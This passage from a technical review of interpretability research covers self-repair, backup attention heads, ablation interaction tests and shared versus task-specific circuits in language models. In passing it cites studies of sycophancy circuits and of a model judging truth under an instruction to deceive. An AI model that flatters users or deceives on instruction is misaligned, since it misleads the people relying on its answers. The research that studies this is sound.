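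#### The nested intervention

To measure how a later neuron or similar component *r* responds, Ahmad and colleagues use one intervention inside another:

1. They hold the core at dose λ while the model processes statement *x*, and record the score.
2. They run the partner statement *x*′ with the core equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and record the activation of *r*.
3. They run *x* again with the core still at dose λ, give *r* the activation from step 2, and record the new score.

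The contribution E_r(λ) is the score in step 1 minus the score in step 3. It is positive if *r* supported the right verdict and negative if *r* worked against it. Both scores come from runs with the core at the same dose, so the core's effect on the score cancels out.

#### The law

For doses between −1 and +1, they report that the contributions lie close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

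Here own_r is what *r* contributes at dose 0, when it cannot get the verdict from the core, and this may differ between true and false statements. The slope γ_r is how much *r*'s contribution changes as the core's signal gets stronger. A component with a positive slope is a *relay*, which adds more to the right answer as the signal strengthens. One with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which adds less or subtracts more.

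A neuron in Mistral 7B has values of about −0.4 for both own_r and γ_r. In the intact model it contributes their sum, about −0.8, to the score of the right verdict. Setting the core to its midpoint (dose 0) raises this contribution to about −0.4, and dose −1 raises it to about 0. An experimenter might call the rise at dose 0 repair, but the neuron still lowers the right verdict's score, only by less than before.

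Ahmad and colleagues selected their candidates from the weights alone, looking for components that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 candidates that the core could affect, they count 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) as following the law.

A candidate passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, so that count does not show that the responses were straight lines. Measurements at doses of +½ and −½, taken after the lines were fitted to three other doses, test the shape better. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in these new measurements, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses predicted them better, with about a sixth of the line's squared error in units of measurement noise. The results therefore show a smooth, roughly proportional response, which is evidence against a sudden switch within this range. Beyond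 a dose of −1, the response levelled off and the law no longer held.

Components whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any ablation. The weights did not predict whether a slope would be positive or negative.

#### Back to the name movers

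The team repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

An eighth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. This head gets much of the core's signal through the copy-suppression head, and when the researchers controlled that head's activity along with the core, the eighth head's response became nearly straight. The remaining two heads showed no measurable response. Both are backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had listed among the four that most resemble regular name movers.

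Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their main results come from one task with a one-word answer, and that ten heads in one model cannot show how general the law is. The IOI results also depend somewhat on the analysis. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and one head that the core cannot affect passed it. They also do not rule out *genuine gating*, in which a component has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

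### Dormant parts or an existing opposition?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup name movers as dormant until the main heads fail. In its experiments, ablating the three name movers lowered a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Ablating the name movers while holding the heads identified by the paper's method at their normal outputs lowered the margin sharply.

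These results show that the later heads carry out the repair, but both accounts predict them. Suppose the core adds 2.0 to a score, and a later head adds 0 while the core is intact and 1.5 without it. Ablating only the core lowers the score by 0.5, ablating only the later head doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0. These effects are the same whether the later head's contribution rises steadily as the core weakens or jumps at some threshold.

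The disagreement is partly about terminology. If a head has own_r = 0.2 and γ_r = −0.2, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.2 once the core is at dose 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* would call it a dormant backup because ablating it in the intact model has no effect, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight because its slope is negative. A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer, as the third name mover does in the intact model.

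The accounts do differ about small changes. A counterweight should respond as soon as the core weakens slightly, whereas a gated backup should do nothing until the signal falls below a threshold. The measurements at half doses favour the gradual response for the heads that follow the law. They are less informative about gating, because the experiment never silences the core. Even at dose 0, the name movers' output is halfway between their outputs for the two names. A backup that becomes active only when no name arrives might never respond in this experiment, which could explain the two heads with flat lines.

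It also seems too early to conclude that self-repair has one cause. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation contributes to it, and normalisation is not a coupling between two components. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, but they replaced one statement's signal with another's, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head's output does. The best reading of the evidence so far is that copy suppression, anti-erasure and some of the backup heads respond in a similar, roughly proportional way, while normalisation adds to the repair separately and gating remains possible.

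If the rest of the model compensates only when the damage passes a threshold, partial ablation would reveal that threshold, because small reductions of the core would cause losses that nothing repairs. If the compensation is proportional to the damage, the same share of the loss is repaired at every step, so turning the core down gradually would still hide part of the loss.

### Two errors in a test of a feature family

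Rushing and Nanda were fairly relaxed about what self-repair means for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. A family test is more fragile because it compares the sizes of effects across features. If an ablation would cause damage *L* to a feature without any repair, and later components make up a share *r* of it, the damage table shows

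D = *L* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model uses one "add one" step for weekdays, months and numbers. The entries below are invented examples of what ablating that step could do.

| Repair after the ablation | Next weekday | Next month | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 90% for every list | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 90% for weekdays and months, none for numbers | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

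#### A shared mechanism looks irrelevant

If later components repair 90% of the damage to every list, the values in the row for the shared step will be close to zero. The experimenter may conclude that the step contributes little to the family, although all three features depended on it in the intact model.

The repair has to be nearly complete for this to happen. With the 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers of Chinchilla, the weekday entry would still be 0.24, which is hard to overlook. On the IOI task, a model can lose far less than that.

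The error is worse in the mixed case, where a common stage feeds a private stage for each list. If later components compensate for the loss of the common stage but not the private ones, the common row disappears from the table and the diagonal remains, which is the pattern the separate-mechanisms hypothesis predicts.

#### A shared mechanism looks like separate ones

In the last row of the table, only numbers seem to depend on the step. An experimenter would probably call that step a number component and look elsewhere for the mechanisms behind weekdays and months.

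Repair could easily be this uneven. A model can store the successor of every weekday and month, but not of every number, so stored pairs might take over for weekdays and months when the general step fails. These pairs are separate mechanisms, but in this example the intact model doesn't use them, and the shared-mechanism hypothesis is about what produces the features in the intact model. Lists that appear often in the training text are more likely to have such a fallback, so common lists would tend to look independent of a shared step and rare ones dependent on it.

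Normalisation can make repair uneven even without stored pairs. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the margin of every list, and the margin is 5 for weekdays and 1.5 for months. Ablating the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.05. The weekday margin becomes 1.05 × 4 = 4.2, a loss of 0.8, and the month margin becomes 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, a loss of 0.975. Normalisation repairs 20% of the weekday loss but only 2.5% of the month loss, because the weekday margin was larger before the ablation.

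Layer order also matters, because only later layers can respond to an ablation. Suppose two heads can both add one to an item in any list, but the earlier head normally does this for weekdays and the later head for numbers. If the earlier head is ablated, the later one can take over the weekdays, so the earlier head's row in the table is almost empty. If the later head is ablated, the earlier one has already run, so numbers fail. The table then shows a component for numbers and none for weekdays, although either head could have handled both.

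A full diagonal is better evidence of separate processing than a single selective row, because repair is less likely to produce a false diagonal across the whole family. For that to happen, several components would have to be shared, and the model would have to repair the loss of each one for every list except one, with a different exception each time. The comparison holds only if the experimenter has also looked for a common stage whose loss the model repairs.

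#### Where to look for the repair

How much repair can affect the result depends on where the experimenter measures the feature. If the experimenter reads the feature's activation in layer 12, a backup in layer 20 cannot restore it, but components between the ablation and layer 12 still can. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect replaces missing features as well as missing contributions to the logits.

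Comparing direct and total effects on the output is much less useful for a generating mechanism in the middle of a model. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because these layers influence the answer mainly through later ones. Similarly, a step that writes "third in the list", which later layers turn into "Wednesday", may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "Wednesday". Its direct effect would then be close to zero with or without self-repair, so comparing it with the total effect could not show how much of the loss later components had made up for.

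## How can redundant parts be detected?

If one component makes up for the loss of another, removing both should do much more damage than the two separate ablations suggest. Testing this takes four measurements on the same prompts: with nothing removed, without component A, without component B, and without either. Suppose these are the average margins of the right answer over a wrong one:

| | B present | B removed |
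|---|---|---|
| A present | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| A removed | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Removing A costs 0.5 and removing B costs 0.2. If the losses simply added up, removing both would cost 0.7, but it costs 4.0. The *interaction* is the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate ones:

I(A, B) = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B) = 4.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 3.3

The interaction also measures how much B's importance grows when A is missing. Removing B has an effect of 0.2 when A is present and 3.5 when A is missing, an increase of 3.3. The effect of removing A grows by the same amount when B is missing, from 0.5 to 3.8. The interaction therefore shows that the two parts can replace each other, but not which is the backup.

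*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the names of logic gates for three ways that parts can combine. The losses below are also invented.

| Relation | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (OR): either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | +4.0 |
| Jointly necessary (AND): both parts are needed | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
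| Additive (ADDER): each part contributes its share | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits remove one part at a time from the intact model, so they can miss parts of an OR gate. Restoring one part at a time to the damaged model can reveal those parts, but it misses parts of an AND gate, because restoring only one half has no effect. In the first example, restoring either A or B alone raises the margin from 1.0 to at least 4.5, which shows that they are redundant. The two-by-two design includes both the removal and the restoration comparisons.

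Researchers use the word "redundancy" for opposite results, so the sign of the interaction needs care. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses it when ablating parts together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In one model, the separate effects of ablating attention heads and MLP components summed to about 7.6, and the joint effect was 1.8 smaller. Two successive steps of one computation could produce such a negative interaction. The study also warns against dividing the interaction by the expected effect. Its largest ratio, 0.68, came from an interaction of only 0.12.

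Counting right answers can also make parts look redundant when they aren't. If two ablations each lower a margin of 5 by 3, the answer stays right after either one alone but not after both, even though their effects simply add. This may explain part of a result in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies models that take in both images and text. In one model, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and 85.5% of those answers did not change when any single head was removed. But single ablations still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the group's effect could be largely a sum of small contributions.

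### Searching for an unknown backup

The two-by-two design assumes that the experimenter already suspects both parts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues start with only one side, a set S of components known to do the job, and search the rest of the model for backups. They measure the effect of removing each candidate *u* twice, once with S present and once with S removed, and rank the candidates by the growth in the effect:

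growth(*u*) = E(z_S − z_{S,*u*}) − E(z₀ − z_*u*)

Here z₀ is the list of logits from the intact model, and the subscripts show which components are missing. E turns a list of logit changes *v* into one number:

E(*v*) = average over prompts of Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²

The weight p_i is the intact model's probability for token *i*, and v̄ is the weighted average change. E is therefore the variance of the logit changes, weighted toward likely tokens. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves E at zero, which is correct because a uniform shift does not change the probabilities.

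A component that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. Computing the score doesn't require a right answer, because it covers the whole vocabulary. However, the score ignores direction, so a head that pushes harder against the right answer after S is removed can rank as high as one that takes over S's role.

If S contains three heads, a candidate can interact with each head, each pair, and all three together, giving seven interactions. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of these interactions. One pass therefore captures them all, though interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

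#### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. Let *q* be 1 while S is present and 0 when it is missing, let *b* be the activation of a backup, and let the model's logits be

z = z_base + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*] *w*

where *w* is the contribution that produces the right answer. In the intact model *q* = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is. Removing the backup changes nothing, and so does adjusting it slightly. A useless component *n* that appears nowhere in the formula gives the same results, and it can have the same activation too. Once S is gone, the bracket equals *b*. Removing the backup now destroys the answer, while removing *n* still has no effect.

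The proof shows that such a case is possible, but it doesn't show that real backups are this well hidden. It also covers only three measurements of each component: its activation, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. Information about how components relate to one another could still reveal a backup.

### Recovering the known backups

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small provides a test because researchers had already identified its three name movers and eight backups. The margin is 2.57 in the intact model, 2.29 without the name movers, 2.27 without the backups and 1.27 without either group. Removing both groups lowers the margin by 1.30, which exceeds the sum of the separate losses, 0.28 and 0.30, by an interaction of 0.72. The effects of removing random heads, in a set of the same size, were roughly additive.

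Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and ranked the other 141 heads without using the labels. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Ranking based on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
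| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

The growth score subtracts a head's importance before the removal from its importance after it. Ranking heads only by their importance after the removal would also include heads that were important all along.

The ranking that scored 0.941 placed only four of the eight backups among its first eight heads, and about six among its first twenty. The intact model also contained more information than was used to get 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength followed that of the name movers from prompt to prompt scored 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name scored 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because the first ranking compares heads with one another and the second uses knowledge of what a name mover does.

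To check whether any equally harmful ablation would bring out the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the output, and depth in the model. With these sets removed instead of the name movers, the ranking scored about 0.40, worse than chance, so the growth depends on which heads are missing.

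Adding one unrelated head to the starting set of three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Starting with only one name mover still gave 0.94, so a short list of well-supported components seems safer than a long speculative one.

#### Stopping the backups from responding

A freezing test checks whether the backups' response repairs the damage, which finding them does not show by itself. The test removes the name movers and holds the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they still make their usual contribution but cannot increase it.

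Freezing the eight known backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, whose results varied widely. The size of the reduction is a poor guide to whether the right heads were chosen. The eight heads that best followed the name movers' output included only three known backups, yet freezing all eight reduced the margin by 1.97.

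The known backups also accounted for only part of the repair. Removing the name movers took away a direct contribution of 2.52 to the margin. The direct contribution of the eight backups then rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads together rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. If a model still works after an experimenter removes the named backups, other components may be compensating.

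A further experiment bears on whether backups switch on suddenly. The researchers turned the name movers' output down in four equal steps, from full strength to zero. The average damage from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, almost a straight line. This supports the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe from an experiment that did not turn the name movers off completely. Because these figures are averages over eight heads, one or two heads could still have a threshold.

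#### Other mechanisms and models

The evidence for other models is less direct because none has a published list of backups to check against. Across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, each tested with three sets of prompts, the growth score agreed in direction with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 cases. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, so growth weakly predicts how much repair an individual head provides.

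In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads, which help the model continue a repeated sequence. They then removed ten more heads with high growth scores and measured the total loss on repeated text relative to the intact model. In every model, this loss was larger than when the ten additional heads were chosen at random, by an average factor of 6.7. Without one model that had a factor of 22, the average is about 3.6. A gradient-based ranking from the intact model did slightly better on average, at 6.9. The method finds important heads in all eight models, but its large advantage on the IOI circuit has not carried over to them.

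### Removing many features at once

Researchers often remove more and more features and measure how the score changes. The resulting curve is easy to misread because a small total effect can have several causes.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations during the IOI task and found features that each respond when a particular name is the right answer. Removing fifteen of them together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of answers right. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways.

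The model may have redundant parts, but the experiment is weak evidence for them. Removing one of these features lowered the margin by about 0.67 when its own name was the answer and hardly affected other prompts. If the answer is "Mary", losing the features for Tom and Jane makes little difference, so most prompts lost perhaps one relevant feature, a small loss compared with a margin of 3.7. Detecting redundancy would require removing two parts that serve the same name. Similarly, removing a feature family's weekday, month and number components together does not test whether any one of the lists has a backup.

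In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed two features that serve the same purpose, the two most specific to French in Gemma 2 2B. They removed them separately and together, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In some layers, removing both harmed prediction of French text by more than the sum of the separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum in every layer.

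The apparent positive interaction in French alone could come from two features that partly replace each other, or from the way the researchers measured damage. They used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which rises faster as a prediction gets worse. Suppose two ablations each lower the right token's logit margin over a single competing token by 2, from 5 to 3 separately and to 1 together. Each ablation alone raises the cross-entropy by 0.04, while both together raise it by 0.31, more than three times the sum, even though there is no redundancy. The ablations mostly did less damage in Spanish and Japanese, so this effect would have been smaller there. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would help to separate the two explanations.

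Removing more features can even weaken the effect of a cumulative ablation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 9B as it judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. The researchers selected 126 features that both influenced this judgement and aligned with a direction for truth, then removed them in order of importance. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The model kept giving valid, confident answers throughout, so the fall was not due to a general breakdown.

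They explain that the last thirty features pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the first 96, so removing them cancelled part of the earlier effect. A two-by-two test with the first 96 features as A and the last thirty as B could check this. If removing B alone shifts the margin in the opposite direction from removing A, simple addition explains the reversal. If removing B alone has no effect, B's influence depends on A being absent. Either way, an experimenter who removed only the full set would have seen a fairly small effect and might have dismissed features that matter a great deal.

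### Shared and private backups in a family

Feature families complicate this further because the main mechanism and its backup can each be shared across features or specific to one. Suppose an "add one" step S serves weekdays, months and numbers. Its backup might be a single component T that can also handle all three lists, or each list might have its own backup, such as a store of weekday pairs. Alternatively, each list might have its own main mechanism, with T as a shared backup.

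The table shows how much each ablation would damage weekdays, months and numbers, in that order, if the backups repaired 90% of every loss.

| Ablation | Shared mechanism, shared backup | Shared mechanism, private backups | Private mechanisms, shared backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism that weekdays use | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| The backup that weekdays use | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
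| Both of these | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Every main mechanism | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Every main mechanism and backup | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last two rows are the same for all three designs. Removing everything that might be involved shows that the parts matter together, but not how the lists share them. To test sharing, an ablation can remove the mechanism and backup of one list, such as weekdays, and then measure all the others. If weekdays, months and numbers all fail, both parts are shared. If only weekdays fail, at least one part is private.

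Separating the second design from the third is harder. In the second, which has private backups, removing S together with the weekday store breaks weekdays, and removing S together with the month store breaks months. In the third, which has private mechanisms, removing T together with a list's own mechanism breaks that list. Both designs therefore have one common component that interacts with a different component for each list. But the shared-mechanism hypothesis concerns what the intact model uses, so it is true of the second design and false of the third.

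The only difference in the table is that removing S alone slightly harms every list, while removing T alone harms none. This small harm is the damage that repair leaves behind, so if repair were complete, the table would show no difference. Freezing a part, or holding it at its normal output, can then distinguish the two cases. Removing S while freezing the weekday store should break weekdays, because the repair depends on the store changing its output. Removing T while freezing the weekday mechanism should have no effect, because that mechanism was already producing the weekdays.

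Freezing can also miss a backup, as the formula from the proof shows. There the backup is always fully active, and a later step ignores it while S is present, so holding it at its normal output would not prevent the repair. The formula treats *q* and *b* alike, so either could be called the mechanism and the other the backup. If a real model had such a pair, with one part shared and the other private, there would be no single answer to whether it uses a shared mechanism.

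*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies three types of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) that resemble a family of features with one shared mechanism. Two attention heads in layer 22 matter for all three types, and joint ablations suggest that these two and a third head can substitute for one another. But the pairwise tests cover only one of the types. Running them on the other two would show whether the same heads can substitute for one another there, or whether those types have different backups.

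For the list family, an experimenter could remove S and search for backups separately on weekdays, months and numbers. If the same heads ranked near the top in all three searches, that would suggest a shared backup, while different heads would suggest that each list has its own. The search picks the largest of many effects, some of which may be large by chance, so the joint ablations that follow should use new prompts.

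### The cost of larger combinations

Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute as models grow. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, while a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this work by fixing S. It needs two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, this took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

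This shortcut works only if S is large enough. If three components can each produce the answer alone, removing any two does not change the answer, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. A search that starts from only one of the three would find neither of the others. Real backups usually compensate only partly, which is why starting from a single name mover was enough to find the backups in GPT-2 small.

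Larger ablations also disrupt more of the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing a model's five main induction heads with removing the whole community of connected heads around them. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads destroyed only 4.7% of the benefit that the model gets from repeated text, which is a good reason to remove more. But in Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the benefit, but the remaining heads could not form a control set with the same spread across layers. The control set had to include 222 of the community's heads, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of the benefit. In another model, removing the community raised the cross-entropy on ordinary text by 4.8, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of more than 100. A model this damaged would fail at weekdays, months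 and numbers whether or not they share a mechanism.

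## If the whole family fails, was it the shared mechanism or general damage?

Weekdays, months and numbers would all fail if an ablation removed an "add one" step that they share. They would also fail if it caused general damage, by removing an MLP block that nearly every prediction depends on or enough miscellaneous parts to leave the model incoherent. Only the first case supports the shared-mechanism hypothesis. Component E in the invented damage table was an example of general damage, since removing it harmed brackets even more than lists. Components like E seem to be common in real models, at least among whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

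### Circuits that serve every task

Li and Subramani studied five models with at most 4 billion parameters each, looking for the parts that matter for six tasks. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, solving the IOI task, answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, answering easy science exam questions, and answering hard ones.

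The researchers paired each of 1,000 prompts per task with an altered copy that had a different answer. They scored each component by how much its output differed between the two prompts, multiplied by how sensitive the right answer's log-probability was to that output. The top-scoring 10% of components formed the prompt's circuit, and components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers then set the task circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did this once for attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and once for single MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

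They compared each circuit with a random set of other components, equal in number and with the same mix of types. *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the random set, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. They also compared the circuits with one another. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses when the experimenter removes task B's circuit, then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

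The table sets these gaps beside necessity, averaged over models and tasks, for two ways of estimating the sensitivity, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts removed | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

In the first row, ablating the circuits did far more damage than ablating random sets, yet the circuits were no more important to their own task than to the others. A random control alone can therefore be misleading. The 5.4-point gap in the second row comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The gap was close to zero in the other three models.

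The circuits found with EAP-IG overlap too much to be specific to one task. On average, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, and in the Gemma models the circuits for logical expressions and indirect object identification (IOI) were identical. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks.

The random control is weaker when a circuit includes most of the model's components of one type. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so there is no random set of the same size and type outside it to compare against. Some of the circuit's measured necessity may only reflect how much more an MLP block contributes than an attention head.

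#### Is reuse a failure?

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One head directed 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which is the same for every prompt. Another attended mostly to the body of the prompt, and often to the key words in the problem, such as the digits in a sum, the "true" and "false" in a logical expression, or the names in an IOI sentence.

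The second head might perform one operation that all these tasks need. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that components are reused because they do general work, since training may favour operations that serve many purposes, such as retrieving an item from the context. In that case, the shared components would be worth studying in their own right. Li and Subramani also mention superposition as a possible cause of the reuse.

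Damage to every task is compatible with both explanations, so it can neither refute a shared mechanism nor support a claim about the list family in particular. If removing a component ruins lists, IOI and science questions, the experimenter has learned that lists depend on something general, but has no reason yet to describe it as "add one".

Earlier researchers often took overlap between circuits as a sign of a shared mechanism. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and interpreted this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that such overlap could also come from heads that every task needs, and they found large overlaps even between addition and science questions.

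### Smaller parts and exclusive parts

Neuron circuits gave much more specific results but describe each task less well. For a typical model and task under EAP-IG, only 3.9% of the neurons in a prompt's own circuit also belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. The other neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

In a preliminary test on only Gemma 2 2B, latents from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons. The average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and blocks, although the latent circuits had only a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits. The damage was only partly specific to each task. When their own latents were removed, addition lost all of its accuracy and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs, but these four tasks still lost 26% to 31% when another task's latents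 were removed.

IOI was an exception. Removing the 256 latents that most IOI prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between prompts. A search for latents shared by weekday, month and number prompts could likewise find latents that represent a comma-separated list.

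A component that appears in only one of two circuits isn't necessarily specific to that circuit's task, so subtracting what the circuits share may not isolate the specific parts. Li and Subramani tried this subtraction with heads and MLP blocks, using a stricter definition of a circuit that included only components found for every prompt. For each pair of tasks, they separately removed the shared components and the components exclusive to either task. Removing the shared components did the most damage for every task except addition. Removing the exclusive components mostly harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

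By contrast, ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Ablating whole heads and blocks can therefore damage one task more than others when that task relies on components the others use less.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, replaced their activations with those from an altered prompt, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

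| Domain of the task whose neurons were ablated | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the size of the parts ablated. Han and colleagues ablated neurons, and Li and Subramani also found specific damage when they ablated neurons. The harm to unrelated tasks needs explaining. It was a few percent in one study and over a quarter of the original accuracy in the other's Gemma 2 2B results.

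The number of neurons is probably one reason. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's neuron circuits contained on average about 0.9% of all neurons, nine times the share that Han and colleagues removed. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the average gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 points to 18.1. Their circuits also varied greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions had about 170 neurons and the circuit for the colour question had about 6,900, so comparing the two partly means comparing a small lesion with a large one.

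The choice of tasks matters too. Half of Li and Subramani's tasks ask for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so some supposedly different tasks require the same final step. Han and colleagues averaged over whole domains, but some domains contain nearly identical tasks, which raise the loss within a domain. For example, three of their eight language tasks test whether a word such as "this" or "these" agrees with its noun.

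Larger models may also separate their computations better, but neither study tested this by applying the same method to small and large models. The choice of replacement value is a less likely explanation, since both teams got similar results with zero and mean ablation. Removing the same number of neurons from the same large model for both sets of tasks would settle most of the question.

Han and colleagues also considered whether tasks in one domain fail together only because they use similar words. GPT-2 represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This counts against vocabulary as the only explanation. Tasks in a domain may still share a few general steps, such as reading numbers, but compute their answers separately.

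### Overlap without a shared cause

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides a test of whether different failures have a common cause when the lesions that produce them contain many of the same attention heads. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, then searched for sets of heads whose removal made the answer resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The targets included Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but has little meaning.

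A classifier trained on patient transcripts scored the answers. The search ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then added them to the lesion in that order until the classifier's probability for the target passed 0.5. It then restored every head that wasn't needed to keep the probability above 0.5.

Across 13 pairs of Broca and Wernicke lesions, each matched by model and prompt, the paired lesions shared 517 heads in total, compared with about 165 expected by chance. The researchers interpret this as entanglement between the two circuits. But the search alone could produce the overlap, because when removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too (the median rank correlation was 0.93). Heads whose removal disrupts fluent speech in any way would rank high in both searches.

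Another comparison tested shared heads directly, using lesions for the same deficit found on two different prompts. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the Broca lesion had 101 heads for the Cinderella prompt and 87 for the sandwich prompt. The two lesions shared 28 heads, five times as many as expected by chance. Removing only those 28 gave a Broca probability of 0.001 on the Cinderella prompt and 0.088 on the sandwich prompt. Seven pairs of lesions had heads in common, and removing only the shared heads did not produce the deficit on either prompt for any pair.

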